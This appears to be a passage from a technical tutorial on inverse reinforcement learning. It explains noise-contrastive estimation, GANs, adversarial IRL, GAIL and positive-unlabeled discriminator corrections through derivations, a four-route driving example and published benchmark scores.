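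This result holds beyond the example. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, J has a single maximum, at p = d. The probabilities sum to one there, even though training doesn't require them to. The proof also requires that the noise source can produce everything the data source can.

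The gradient shows what the noise does. Demonstrations raise the reward of τ by d(τ)(1 − h(τ)), and noise samples lower it by q(τ)h(τ). By the definition of h, q(τ)h(τ) equals p(τ)(1 − h(τ)), so the total is

(1 − h(τ)) · (d(τ) − p(τ)).

The first factor is the classifier's probability that τ is noise. If c has the right value, the second is the likelihood gradient from the previous section. The noise distribution therefore affects how fast each trajectory's reward changes, but not whether it rises or falls. The labels mark where a trajectory came from rather than how good it is, so a trajectory that appears many times with the label 0 still gains reward if the demonstrators take it more often than the model predicts.

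The first factor also explains why the choice of noise matters. If the noise source never produces a trajectory, h is 1 on that trajectory and its reward doesn't change. Importance sampling has the same problem. If the noise is very unlike the demonstrations, h is close to 1 on every demonstration and learning nearly stops. Gutmann and Hyvärinen use this intuition to explain why the noise should resemble the data. For example, a robot's random arm movements are so much jerkier than a person's demonstrations that a classifier could separate the two without learning anything about the task.

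Adding more noise also helps. With ν noise samples for every demonstration, h becomes p/(p + νq), and the formula for the gradient stays the same. As ν grows, 1 − h approaches 1 and the gradient approaches that of maximum likelihood. Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that, for normalized models and large samples, the NCE estimate also becomes as accurate as maximum likelihood as ν grows, whatever the noise. If the noise has exactly the data's distribution, the variance is twice that of maximum likelihood at ν = 1 and 1.1 times at ν = 10. *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* still describes the best choice of noise for a limited budget as an open question.

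### Copying the model into the noise

Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggested drawing the noise from a preliminary model fitted to the data, so that the noise resembles the data. Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, goes further and copies the current model into the noise source after every learning step. The gradient of this method, called self-contrastive estimation, is exactly half that of maximum likelihood.

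To derive this, write E_d for an average over the demonstrations and E_q for an average over the noise. Then

J = E_d[log p − log(p + q)] + E_q[log q − log(p + q)].

Differentiate with respect to the model's parameters, treating q as a constant. The derivative of log(p + q) is ∇p/(p + q), which equals h∇log p. Now use the fact that q is a copy of p, so h = ½:

∇J = ½E_d[∇log p] − ½E_q[∇log p].

The second term is zero. Because q equals p, E_q[∇log p] = Σ p∇log p = Σ ∇p = ∇Σ p, which is the gradient of a constant, since the probabilities always sum to one. This leaves ½E_d[∇log p], half the gradient of the log-likelihood. The factor of one half only changes the step size.

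The negative examples contribute nothing on average because this derivation uses a normalized model, so log p already contains −log Z and the subtraction takes place inside the term for the demonstrations. If Z is instead a separate parameter that currently has its correct value, ∇log p is simply ∇r, the noise term becomes −½E_q[∇r], and all the subtraction comes from the negative examples. The total is ½(E_d[∇r] − E_p[∇r]) either way, where E_p is an average under the model. With Z separate, the negative examples therefore subtract the same average, E_p[∇r], that the derivative of log Z subtracts in the likelihood view.

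The copy must stay fixed during differentiation. If q changed along with p, h would equal ½ for all parameter values, so J would always be −2 log 2 (about −1.39) and its gradient would be zero. With a fixed copy, the derivative shows how to move the model away from its current predictions and toward the demonstrations. Each new copy resets J to −1.39, so J cannot be used to track learning. Goodfellow notes that maximum likelihood maximizes a single function, whereas self-contrastive estimation takes each step on a new function.

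Exact copying requires samples from the current model, and getting them is the hard part of IRL.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains the source of its negative examples, a generator that turns random numbers into samples such as images. Its discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that an item came from the data, and it minimizes the same logistic loss as in NCE. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as data, so the negative examples become harder to distinguish from data as training goes on. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police.

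For a fixed generator with density q, the best possible discriminator outputs d/(d + q). If training succeeds completely, the generator's samples have the same distribution as the data and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere.

The generator's original loss is the average of log(1 − h) over its samples. This loss is almost flat when the discriminator confidently rejects the samples, so a poor generator gets little gradient to learn from. A common alternative, the average of −log h, is steep in that region. Adding the two gives log(1 − h) − log h, which is the right choice for IRL.

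### The equivalence with guided cost learning

In IRL, the policy plays the part of the generator and produces trajectories. A typical image generator can't report how probable its own output was, but a policy can, because it assigns a probability to every action. Finn and colleagues, in their paper on GANs and IRL, build this information into the discriminator:

h(τ) = (exp(r(τ))/Z) / (exp(r(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

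This is the NCE classifier with the current policy as the noise source. The logarithm of the odds h/(1 − h) is r(τ) − log Z − log q(τ), so an ordinary neural network classifier needs little modification. The network outputs the reward, log Z is an adjustable offset, and the program subtracts the known value of log q(τ). The next section covers discriminators without this structure.

Finn and colleagues prove that training this network is the same as running guided cost learning, the method from the previous section that estimates Z with samples from a policy trained along with the reward. Write p for exp(r)/Z. The discriminator's loss is then

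−J = log Z − E_d[r] − E_q[log q] + E_d[log(p + q)] + E_q[log(p + q)].

**The best Z is an importance-sampling estimate.** Raising log Z by a small amount lowers p in the same proportion, so the derivative of the loss with respect to log Z is 1 − E_d[h] − E_q[h]. Setting this to zero and solving for Z gives

Z = average of exp(r(τ)) / (½p(τ) + ½q(τ)),

taken over a pool that is half demonstrations and half samples. It is the same kind of estimate that guided cost learning makes when it mixes demonstrations into its samples. Since p on the right-hand side contains Z too, the discriminator approaches this value by training instead of computing it in one pass.

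**The reward gradient is the same.** Differentiating J with respect to the parameters of the reward gives

∇J = E_d[∇r] − (E_d[h∇r] + E_q[h∇r]).

Guided cost learning subtracts a weighted average of ∇r over the pool. Each sample's weight is exp(r)/(½p + ½q) divided by the mean of that ratio over the pool. The mean is Z, so the weight becomes p/(½p + ½q) = 2h. Averaging 2h∇r over a pool with equal halves gives the expression in parentheses.

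**The generator's loss is the maximum-entropy policy loss.** Since h/(1 − h) = p/q, the average of log(1 − h) − log h over the samples is

E_q[log q − log p] = log Z − E_q[r] + E_q[log q].

Because log Z is part of the discriminator, the policy cannot change it. The rest of the policy's objective is the negative of the sum of its average reward and its entropy, so minimizing the objective trains the policy to collect reward while keeping its behavior as varied as it can. Guided cost learning trains its policy on the same objective.

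The equivalence requires that the learner be able to compute q. When outcomes are random, it also requires that the model of the demonstrator include the environment's probabilities, which then cancel as they do in relative entropy IRL. Finn and colleagues contrast their method with an energy-based model by Kim and Bengio, which does not use the generator's density. Kim and Bengio's estimate of the partition function has no importance weights and is correct only once the generator samples correctly from the model.

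Computing the weights also requires the demonstrators' own probabilities, which guided cost learning approximated with a fitted distribution. The discriminator instead uses the current model p, which is a poor approximation early in training. Finally, the proof holds the denominator ½p + ½q fixed when differentiating the estimate of log Z, because the denominator describes where the samples came from, which does not change with the reward. Self-contrastive estimation holds its copy fixed for much the same reason.

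### The four-route example again

Take a policy that chooses each of the four routes equally often, and set all rewards to 0. The best Z is then 4, h is ½ on every route, and the discriminator's gradient is:

| Route | Demonstrations | Subtracted term, ½(d + q) | Discriminator gradient | Exact likelihood gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
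| C | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

Each entry is half its exact value, as Goodfellow's result implies, because the policy is an exact copy of the model. The error comes from the subtracted term, which puts route A's predicted share at one half, although the model predicts A on only a quarter of trips. Half the pool consists of demonstrations, where A is more common than in the model, and the weights treat these demonstrations as samples from the model. Using the true d in the weights would give the exact gradient. The equivalence is therefore with an approximate version of maximum-entropy IRL, whose error disappears as the model approaches the data.

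When the policy is not a copy of the model, the discrepancy is no longer just a factor of one half. Suppose the policy takes D on one trip in a hundred and divides the rest equally among A, B and C. The best Z is now about 3.06 instead of 4, and the gradient is about (0.21, −0.04, −0.16, −0.01). Route D hardly loses any reward, and B loses some although its predicted share should be right. But the estimate is much steadier, because the discriminator's gradient gives each sample of D a weight of h, which never exceeds 1, whereas plain importance sampling gave it a weight of 100. The drawback is that the classifier responds slowly to behavior that the policy rarely tries. As in guided cost learning, retraining the policy can make up for this by leading it to try D more often.

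### Adversarial IRL

Finn and colleagues did not test their discriminator, but Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) did in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and it worked badly. They gave each method 50 demonstrations of several simulated control tasks. On the ant, a four-legged robot, the policy trained with the trajectory discriminator scored 461, compared with 1,538 for the expert that produced the demonstrations. On a swimming task, it scored −10.6, about the same as random behavior at −11.5. Fu and colleagues found that a classifier of whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor training signal. A long trajectory contains many incidental details that distinguish it from 50 others.

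Their own method, adversarial IRL, classifies single steps. A step consists of a state s and an action a, and the discriminator is

h(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing a in s, and f is a learned function. The policy receives log h − log(1 − h) as its reward, which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s), so it again maximizes the learned function plus a bonus for randomness. On the same tasks, this version scored 1,239 for the ant and 139.1 for the swimmer, where the expert scored 141.1.

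The formula has no Z because f absorbs it. If training reaches its optimum, f(s, a) equals the logarithm of the demonstrators' probability of choosing a in s. In the causal-entropy model, that logarithm is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the value of the action and V(s), the soft value of the state, is the log partition function of what follows. In effect, f is a reward with each state's normalizing term already subtracted.

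Gleave and Toyer show that the discriminator's gradient is again half that of the maximum-entropy likelihood if f is the advantage for the current reward, the policy is optimal for that reward, outcomes are deterministic and later rewards are not discounted. The theorem makes the method's good results less surprising, but it does not prove that the method converges because, as they point out, nothing forces f to be an advantage during training.

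### When the learned reward transfers

An advantage is a good training signal in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but it can mislead elsewhere. Suppose drivers turn left at a corner because the left turn leads to a bridge. The advantage gives that left turn a high reward. If roadworks later turn that route into a dead end, a planner using the old advantage will still turn left. A planner using the drivers' actual preference, to reach the other side of the river quickly, would head for another bridge.

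A result on reward shaping by Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999 describes the ambiguity. Take any function Φ of the state and replace the reward r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The added terms largely cancel from one step to the next, so the optimal policy does not change. Without knowledge of the environment's dynamics, these are the only additions that are guaranteed to have no effect. Demonstrations from one environment therefore can't tell a reward from its shaped versions. The advantage is one of these versions, with Φ = V. Since V depends on which state each action leads to, a reward that has absorbed V into its values for particular actions becomes wrong when the dynamics change.

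Fu and colleagues give the shaping a place of its own in the discriminator:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here g and Φ are separate neural networks. After training, the learner discards Φ and keeps g. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot represent which action the demonstrators preferred.

The argument that g recovers the true reward is short. Suppose outcomes are deterministic and the true reward r(s) also depends only on the state. At the optimum, f equals the advantage, r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting the two expressions equal and collecting terms gives

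[g(s) − Φ(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)].

Because the left side depends only on s and the right side only on s′, V − Φ must have the same value at every state that can follow s. Two states are linked if they share a possible predecessor. If chains of these links connect all the states, V − Φ is constant everywhere, and g equals r up to a constant.

Fu and colleagues call this requirement decomposability, and Gleave and Toyer describe a simple environment that fails it. The environment is a grid colored like a checkerboard, where every move goes to a neighboring cell of the other color, so no chain connects the two colors. A learner could add a bonus to every white cell without affecting the fit, because every path visits white on every second step. But if a later version of the grid let the agent stay in place, the agent could remain on a white cell and collect the bonus indefinitely.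 Including a "stay" action during training removes the ambiguity.

It is less clear how often real problems satisfy the requirement. Fu and colleagues state that all their test environments satisfy it. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks do, including tasks from the same family of physics simulations. They also stress that the theorem assumes training has reached a global optimum, which nobody can guarantee. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) lists adversarial methods among the scalable tools of IRL but still describes identifying the reward as a basic challenge for the field.

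The experiments support the theory where its assumptions hold, and partly support it where they may not. In small random environments with 16 states, Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, it became a shaped advantage. After they changed the dynamics, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained on the action-dependent reward did only slightly better than chance.

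They then moved the wall in a maze to block the demonstrated path, and only the state-only version of adversarial IRL reliably found the new way to the goal. In a harder test, they learned a reward from the intact ant, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the learned reward made the ant turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. This policy scored 130, while a policy copied over from an adversarial method that doesn't recover a reward scored −59. The learned reward clearly carried over, but a policy trained on the true reward scored 316, more than twice as much.

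Restricting g to states also lowers performance when nothing changes between training and testing. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840. The designer has to decide beforehand whether the task's real reward depends only on the state, and the demonstrations are not enough to determine this.

### What NCE and GANs learn

NCE and GANs use the same loss, but Goodfellow argues that they differ in what they train, not only in their source of noise. NCE learns a probability model inside the classifier and keeps the noise source fixed, while a GAN learns the generator and uses the classifier only to train it.

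| Method | What it is meant to learn | Source of negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| NCE | Model inside the classifier | Fixed noise |
| Self-contrastive estimation | Model inside the classifier | Copy of the model, renewed after every step |
| Standard GAN | Generator | Generator, trained to mislead the classifier |
| Network of Finn and colleagues | Reward inside the classifier, and a policy | Policy, trained on the reward |

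Self-contrastive estimation reproduces maximum likelihood by pairing a learned classifier with the right generator, but Goodfellow shows that pairing a learned generator with the right classifier does not. To lower the average of log(1 − h) over its samples, the generator makes each sample more likely in proportion to −log(1 − h). Maximum likelihood would require this weight to be d/q, the ratio of the data's density to the generator's. A perfectly trained discriminator has h = d/(d + q), so the weight is log(1 + d/q), which rises with d/q but much more slowly.

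The GAN's update differs from the likelihood gradient in direction as well as size. Suppose the generator chooses each of the four routes equally often and has one adjustable score per route, with probabilities proportional to the exponentiated scores. The density ratios are 3, 1, 0 and 0, and using them as the signal changes the scores by (0.50, 0, −0.25, −0.25), which is the exact likelihood gradient. The GAN's signals are 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0, and they change the scores by (0.22, 0.04, −0.13, −0.13), raising route B's score even though the generator already takes that route as often as the drivers do.

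The discriminator contains the information needed for maximum likelihood, because its odds h/(1 − h) equal d/q. The generator could use these odds as its training signal, but then it would no longer be playing the game that defines a GAN. Goodfellow also found that the variance is too high in practice. An untrained generator almost never produces anything like the data, so the few samples that do resemble it determine the whole gradient. Importance sampling has the same problem with rare, heavily weighted samples.

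Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, got around the limit another way, by replacing the logistic loss with a family of losses, each of which makes the generator minimize a different measure of the distance between two distributions. One of these measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the generator, and minimizing it amounts to maximizing likelihood. Goodfellow's limit therefore applies to the classification loss, not to adversarial training in general. The choice of divergence may also matter little in practice for images. Goodfellow notes that GANs trained to minimize this divergence still produce sharp images and still cover only a few of the varieties in the data, so the choice of divergence does not explain either result.

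Adversarial training may also fail to converge. Maximum likelihood and NCE each maximize a fixed function with an upper bound, so training will settle somewhere, even if not at the best point. In a GAN, the generator and discriminator change each other's objectives. Goodfellow points out that the existing proofs of convergence assume a convexity that neural networks lack, and that the two networks might cycle indefinitely. Adversarial IRL has the same weakness, since its reward and policy also train against each other.

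The limit on generators is consistent with the equivalence that Finn and colleagues proved, because their probability model is the reward inside the discriminator. The reward follows the approximate likelihood gradient, while the policy minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the policy to the model. The two directions of the divergence have the same solution if the policy is flexible enough to match the model exactly. Otherwise their solutions can differ considerably. When Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians, the best fit had a mean of 1.01 under the likelihood direction and 1.58 under the reverse direction. A roboticist who keeps only the policy may therefore get behavior that maximum likelihood would not have produced, even if the reward was a good fit.

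## The matching view: the learner's samples are a comparison set

A roboticist who wants a robot to pour almonds may have no further use for a reward once the robot can pour. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) note that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the behavior that the learned reward produces, and they ask why the learner should learn a reward at all. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy to match the distribution of the demonstrators' behavior. Comparing the learner's samples with the demonstrations shows what the learner currently does too often or too rarely, and no sample counts as bad in itself.

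### The occupancy measure

To compare the two behaviors, Ho and Ermon describe each by its occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), summed over the time steps t.

P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in state s at step t, and the discount factor γ gives later visits less weight. Without discounting, ρ(s, a) on a road map is the average number of times per trip that a driver makes a particular turn.

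A policy's average total reward is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average total reward for any r(s, a). The occupancy measure also determines the policy. If drivers pass a certain corner on 40 percent of trips and turn left there on 10 percent of all trips, they turn left at that corner with probability ¼. A learner that matches the demonstrators' occupancy measure therefore matches their policy in every state they visit.

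### From IRL to matching

Write d(s, a) for the demonstrators' occupancy measure, q(s, a) for the learner's, and E_d[r] and E_q[r] for the average total rewards of the two. Ho and Ermon begin with maximum causal entropy IRL, which chooses r to maximize

E_d[r] − max over π of (E_q[r] + H(π)) − ψ(r).

H(π) is the policy's causal entropy, and ψ(r) is a penalty that limits overfitting. On a road map without discounting, the middle term equals log Z, so without the penalty this is the likelihood objective. Reinforcement learning on the resulting reward then produces a policy. Ho and Ermon prove that these two steps together yield the policy that minimizes

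G(d, q) − H(π), where G(d, q) = max over r of (E_d[r] − E_q[r] − ψ(r)).

G is the largest advantage, after subtracting the penalty, that any reward function could give the demonstrators over the learner. The proof swaps the order of the two optimizations, so the policy is optimized against the reward function least favorable to it. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still presents GAIL this way and swaps the order under the assumption that the reward can be any function of state and action. Neural network rewards satisfy this assumption only approximately.

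Suppose there is no penalty. If the learner makes some turn less often than the demonstrators do, raising the reward of that turn increases the demonstrators' advantage without limit. If the learner makes the turn more often than they do, lowering its reward has the same effect. G is therefore finite only if d and q agree everywhere, so the final policy matches the demonstrators exactly. The rewards act as multipliers that enforce this match, just as the weights θ enforced matching features in the derivation of the maximum-entropy model.

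Exact matching is impractical with real data. Most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in a few demonstrations, and Ho and Ermon point out that the learner would have to avoid all of these pairs merely because the data are sparse. A suitable penalty relaxes the requirement. Abbeel and Ng's earlier method corresponds to a penalty that permits only weighted sums of features, with a limit on the size of the weights. G is then the distance between the demonstrators' average feature counts and the learner's. This method works in large environments, but a policy can match every chosen feature and still behave differently from the demonstrators.

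### How the penalty produces a discriminator

GAIL allows any positive reward and uses the penalty

ψ(r) = E_d[r − log(1 − exp(−r))].

Inside G, the first part of this penalty cancels E_d[r], which leaves

E_d[log(1 − exp(−r))] − E_q[r].

Now define h = 1 − exp(−r), which lies between 0 and 1. Then r = −log(1 − h), and the expression becomes

E_d[log h] + E_q[log(1 − h)].

This is the objective J from the classification view, where h is the discriminator's probability that a state-action pair came from a demonstration. The matching view leads to a classifier because, under this particular penalty, finding the reward that best separates the two behaviors is the same problem as classifying state-action pairs by which behavior produced them.

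The best discriminator follows from calculus. Each pair contributes d log h + q log(1 − h), and setting the derivative d/h − q/(1 − h) to zero gives

h = d/(d + q), so that log(h/(1 − h)) = log(d/q).

The log-odds of an unconstrained discriminator are therefore the logarithm of a density ratio, which compares how often the demonstrators and the learner do something. Substituting this h into the objective, with d and q rescaled to sum to one, gives

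KL(d ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m) − 2 log 2, where m = ½(d + q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two divergences add up to the Jensen–Shannon divergence (some definitions halve it), which is zero only when d equals q. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) contains the same result for images. GAIL minimizes this divergence, with an optional bonus for entropy, by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
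2. Update the discriminator to distinguish them from the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy with −log(1 − h) as its reward, limiting how much the policy can change in one step.

### What the score means on the four routes

In the four-route example, each route is a single choice, so its occupancy is its share of trips. The drivers took A on 75 percent of trips and B on 25 percent. The table gives the best discriminator's log-odds for three learners.

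| Learner's shares of A, B, C and D | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.10 | 0 | −∞ |
| 85%, 10%, 4%, 1% | −0.13 | 0.92 | −∞ |
| 75%, 25%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The uniform learner gets a sensible ranking, with A above B and both above C and D. The second learner takes A too often, so B now scores higher than A. The drivers' preferences are the same in both rows, but the ranking changes because the score measures which routes each learner should take more often. That is useful for correcting the learner but is weak evidence of which route is best. A new policy trained to maximize the second row's score would take B on every trip.

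When the learner matches the drivers, A and B both score zero, so the scores don't show that drivers prefer A. Fu and colleagues give this as the reason GAIL's discriminator cannot serve as a reward, and *f-IRL* (2020) makes the same objection to adversarial imitation methods in general. Both say the final discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, which is slightly too strong. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) limits the claim to state-action pairs that come from both policies. Routes C and D no longer appear in either the drivers' or the learner's samples, so the loss does not constrain their scores. A neural network may or may not keep the low scores it gave them earlier in training.

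The reward keeps changing as the policy improves, and it is arbitrary in regions that neither the demonstrations nor the learner has visited. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) links both properties to unstable training and proposes a fixed reward instead.

Different formulas for turning the score into a reward give different constants once the behaviors match. Ho and Ermon's reward, −log(1 − h), becomes log 2, or about 0.69, on every step, while the log-odds become zero. The difference matters when episodes vary in length. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) observes that −log(1 − h) is never negative, whereas implementations implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends. The formula therefore gives the learner a bonus for staying alive, regardless of the demonstrations. This suits a walking robot but not a task that the learner should finish as quickly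 as possible.

The comparison also works without demonstrations. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, specified target distributions by hand and trained simulated robots to match them. One robot arm learned to trace a wave on an imaginary cylinder, and another learned to push a block around a region of a table as evenly as possible. No position in that region is wrong, but a policy that spends too much time in one corner gets a lower score there. The learner's samples get the same label as in GAIL, even though they aren't examples of bad behavior.

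### GAIL's original experiments

In 2016, Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running with a humanoid body that has 17 controls. They trained an expert on each task's true reward and recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. They used 1 to 10 demonstrations for the simplest tasks, 4 to 25 for most of the others, and 80 to 240 for the humanoid.

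"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" compared GAIL with behavioral cloning and two apprenticeship methods. Feature expectation matching minimizes the distance between the learner's and the expert's average feature counts, and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning minimizes the learner's shortfall on the worst single feature. All the policies were neural networks of the same size. The table shows average scores on four of the harder tasks.

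| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioral cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic method | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Half-Cheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
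| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

Given four demonstrations on Hopper, a one-legged robot, feature matching did as well as the expert, while cloning failed. Comparing the learner's behavior with the demonstrations was evidently enough there, and the discriminator added little. On the ant, both apprenticeship methods scored below random actions' score of −70. Matching a fixed set of features was not enough, and a discriminator that could represent any difference between the learner's behavior and the demonstrations did far better.

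On Reacher, where a simulated arm moves to a target, cloning beat GAIL with four demonstrations, scoring −11 compared with −67 for GAIL and −43 for random actions. An entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32. With 11 demonstrations, cloning and GAIL were about equal. In Ho and Ermon's figures for Mountain Car, feature matching was slightly ahead of GAIL in several cases, by margins well within the noise, although they write that GAIL always beat the other methods on the three simplest tasks, which include Mountain Car.

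GAIL needed few demonstrations but many samples from its own policies. Four demonstrations contain about 200 state-action pairs, whereas the half-cheetah, hopper, walker and ant policies each trained on 25 million pairs that they generated themselves. Ho and Ermon note that this is comparable to the number the experts needed to learn from the true reward. Cloning used no samples of its own, so the comparison shows what GAIL can do when demonstrations are scarce and simulated samples are easy to get.

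### When the match is imperfect

Perfect cloning and perfect matching both reproduce the demonstrators' policy, so the methods differ only in their errors. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that several imitation methods minimize different divergences from the demonstrators. If half of the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a limited policy may average the two and hit the obstacle. Ke and colleagues argue that both cloning and GAIL often make this kind of error and recommend the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which favors committing to one side.

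Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether the choice of divergence explains why adversarial methods beat cloning. Cloning uses the forward divergence, but only over actions in states that the demonstrators visited. Adversarial IRL uses the reverse divergence over states and actions together. They therefore designed a third method to minimize the forward divergence over states and actions together. On the ant robot, with four demonstrations, cloning scored 82, adversarial IRL 6,024 and the new method 6,607. The pattern was similar on three other robots, with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations.

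They concluded that the gain comes mainly from matching the states the learner visits, not from the direction of the divergence. A cloned policy gets no correction when a small error leads it to an unfamiliar state. The evidence is good for these tasks, although each result rests on three training runs. It does not settle Ke and colleagues' point, because the tasks did not include demonstrators who behave in several distinct ways.

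### Getting a reward back

The likelihood and classification views, however, separate the reward from the learner. The matching score is log d − log q, so adding log q gives log d, which depends only on the demonstrators. For the second learner in the table of scores, A's score of −0.13 plus log 0.85 is −0.29, and B's score of 0.92 plus log 0.10 is −1.39. The difference is log 3, or 1.10, which equals the gap in the maximum-entropy reward. The same calculation gives 1.10 for the uniform learner and for the one that matches the drivers.

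Finn and colleagues build this correction into their structured discriminator by supplying q. They point out that the best discriminator is then the same for every learner, which they suggest may make training more stable. GAIL, by contrast, leaves the reward implicit in the discriminator, which the user discards after training.

This reply is convincing for whole routes but weaker for single steps. Once the learner matches the demonstrators, the corrected score for an action is log π(a|s), which anyone with GAIL's final policy can compute. This score is again the advantage, so recovering a reward that works in a new environment still requires further assumptions, such as adversarial IRL's restriction to rewards that depend only on the state.

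### Wanting a policy or a reward

If the goal is to imitate the demonstrators in the environment where they acted, losing the reward matters little. Fu and colleagues tested GAIL against adversarial IRL and call the overall difference negligible. GAIL scored higher on the ant (1,359 to 1,239) and lower on the half-cheetah (1,643 to 1,840).

The result changes when the environment changes. GAIL produced the copied policy that failed on the ant with two disabled legs. That comparison favored adversarial IRL partly because only its policy could be trained with the disabled legs. GAIL treats the policy as the only goal, so it left no reward for further training. Rawat and Rust add that even a discriminator saved during training would transfer poorly, since occupancy measures reflect the training environment as well as the demonstrators' preferences.

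Even an accurate policy is not enough for some purposes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market, where new cars had long carried one of the world's highest taxes. A policy that copied buyers' behavior under that tax could not predict what they would do under a much lower one, because the data contained little variation in the tax. The researchers instead estimated buyers' preferences and used them to calculate the effects of other tax rates.

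## The unlabeled-data view: some of the learner's samples are good behavior

People who train a robot by imitation often want it to complete a task, rather than to learn a reward or copy the demonstrators exactly. A robot that stacks one block on another has succeeded even if its arm moved differently from the demonstrator's. By this standard, each of the learner's trajectories is a success or a failure, but nobody has recorded which. The unlabeled-data view therefore treats the learner's samples as a mixture of the two and trains the discriminator to separate successes from failures, instead of demonstrations from the learner's samples.

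### False negatives

GAIL's discriminator labels all of the learner's samples 0, including the successes. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) calls these successes false negatives. They are rare early in training, because a policy that acts at random almost never succeeds, but they become more common as the policy improves.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe how the discriminator may overfit as the learner improves. While the learner fails, the discriminator can separate the learner's samples from the demonstrations by checking whether the robot completed the task. Once the learner succeeds, that check no longer separates them, and the discriminator can reduce its loss further only by using irrelevant details, such as the lighting in the demonstrators' videos. It then recognizes the particular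 recordings instead of the behavior they share. Successes and failures end up with similarly low rewards, which give the policy little to learn from. Żołna and colleagues offer this as an explanation for GAIL's unstable performance at high success rates.

Labeling the learner's successes as negatives lowers the score of success, but it brings that score down to the score of failure only if the discriminator can tell the learner's successes from the demonstrators'. Suppose that every demonstration succeeds and that the learner's successes look exactly like the demonstrations. If the learner succeeds on 60 percent of its attempts, the best discriminator, h = d/(d + q), outputs 1/(1 + 0.6), or 0.63, for a success and 0 for a failure. If the learner succeeds on 99 percent of its attempts, the outputs are 0.50 and 0.

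### The correction

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier from positive examples and a mixed, unlabeled set. To apply it here, let η be the share of the learner's trajectories that succeed, and let n(τ) be the distribution of its failures. If the learner's successes are distributed like the demonstrations, then

q(τ) = η d(τ) + (1 − η) n(τ).

If someone had labeled the failures, the discriminator could minimize

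η E_d[−log h] + (1 − η) E_n[−log(1 − h)].

The first term is the loss on successes and the second is the loss on failures. Nobody has labeled the failures, but the mixture formula supplies the second term anyway. Solve it for (1 − η) n(τ) and average −log(1 − h) over both sides:

(1 − η) E_n[−log(1 − h)] = E_q[−log(1 − h)] − η E_d[−log(1 − h)].

The loss on the failures equals the loss on all the learner's samples minus η times the loss on the demonstrations if they were labeled 0. Computing this difference requires only demonstrations and unlabeled samples.

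In the example with 60 percent successes, ordinary labels give successes a weight of 0.6 as negatives and failures a weight of 0.4. Subtracting the demonstrations, weighted by 0.6, reduces the weight on successes to 0 and leaves the weight on failures at 0.4. The best discriminator then outputs 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

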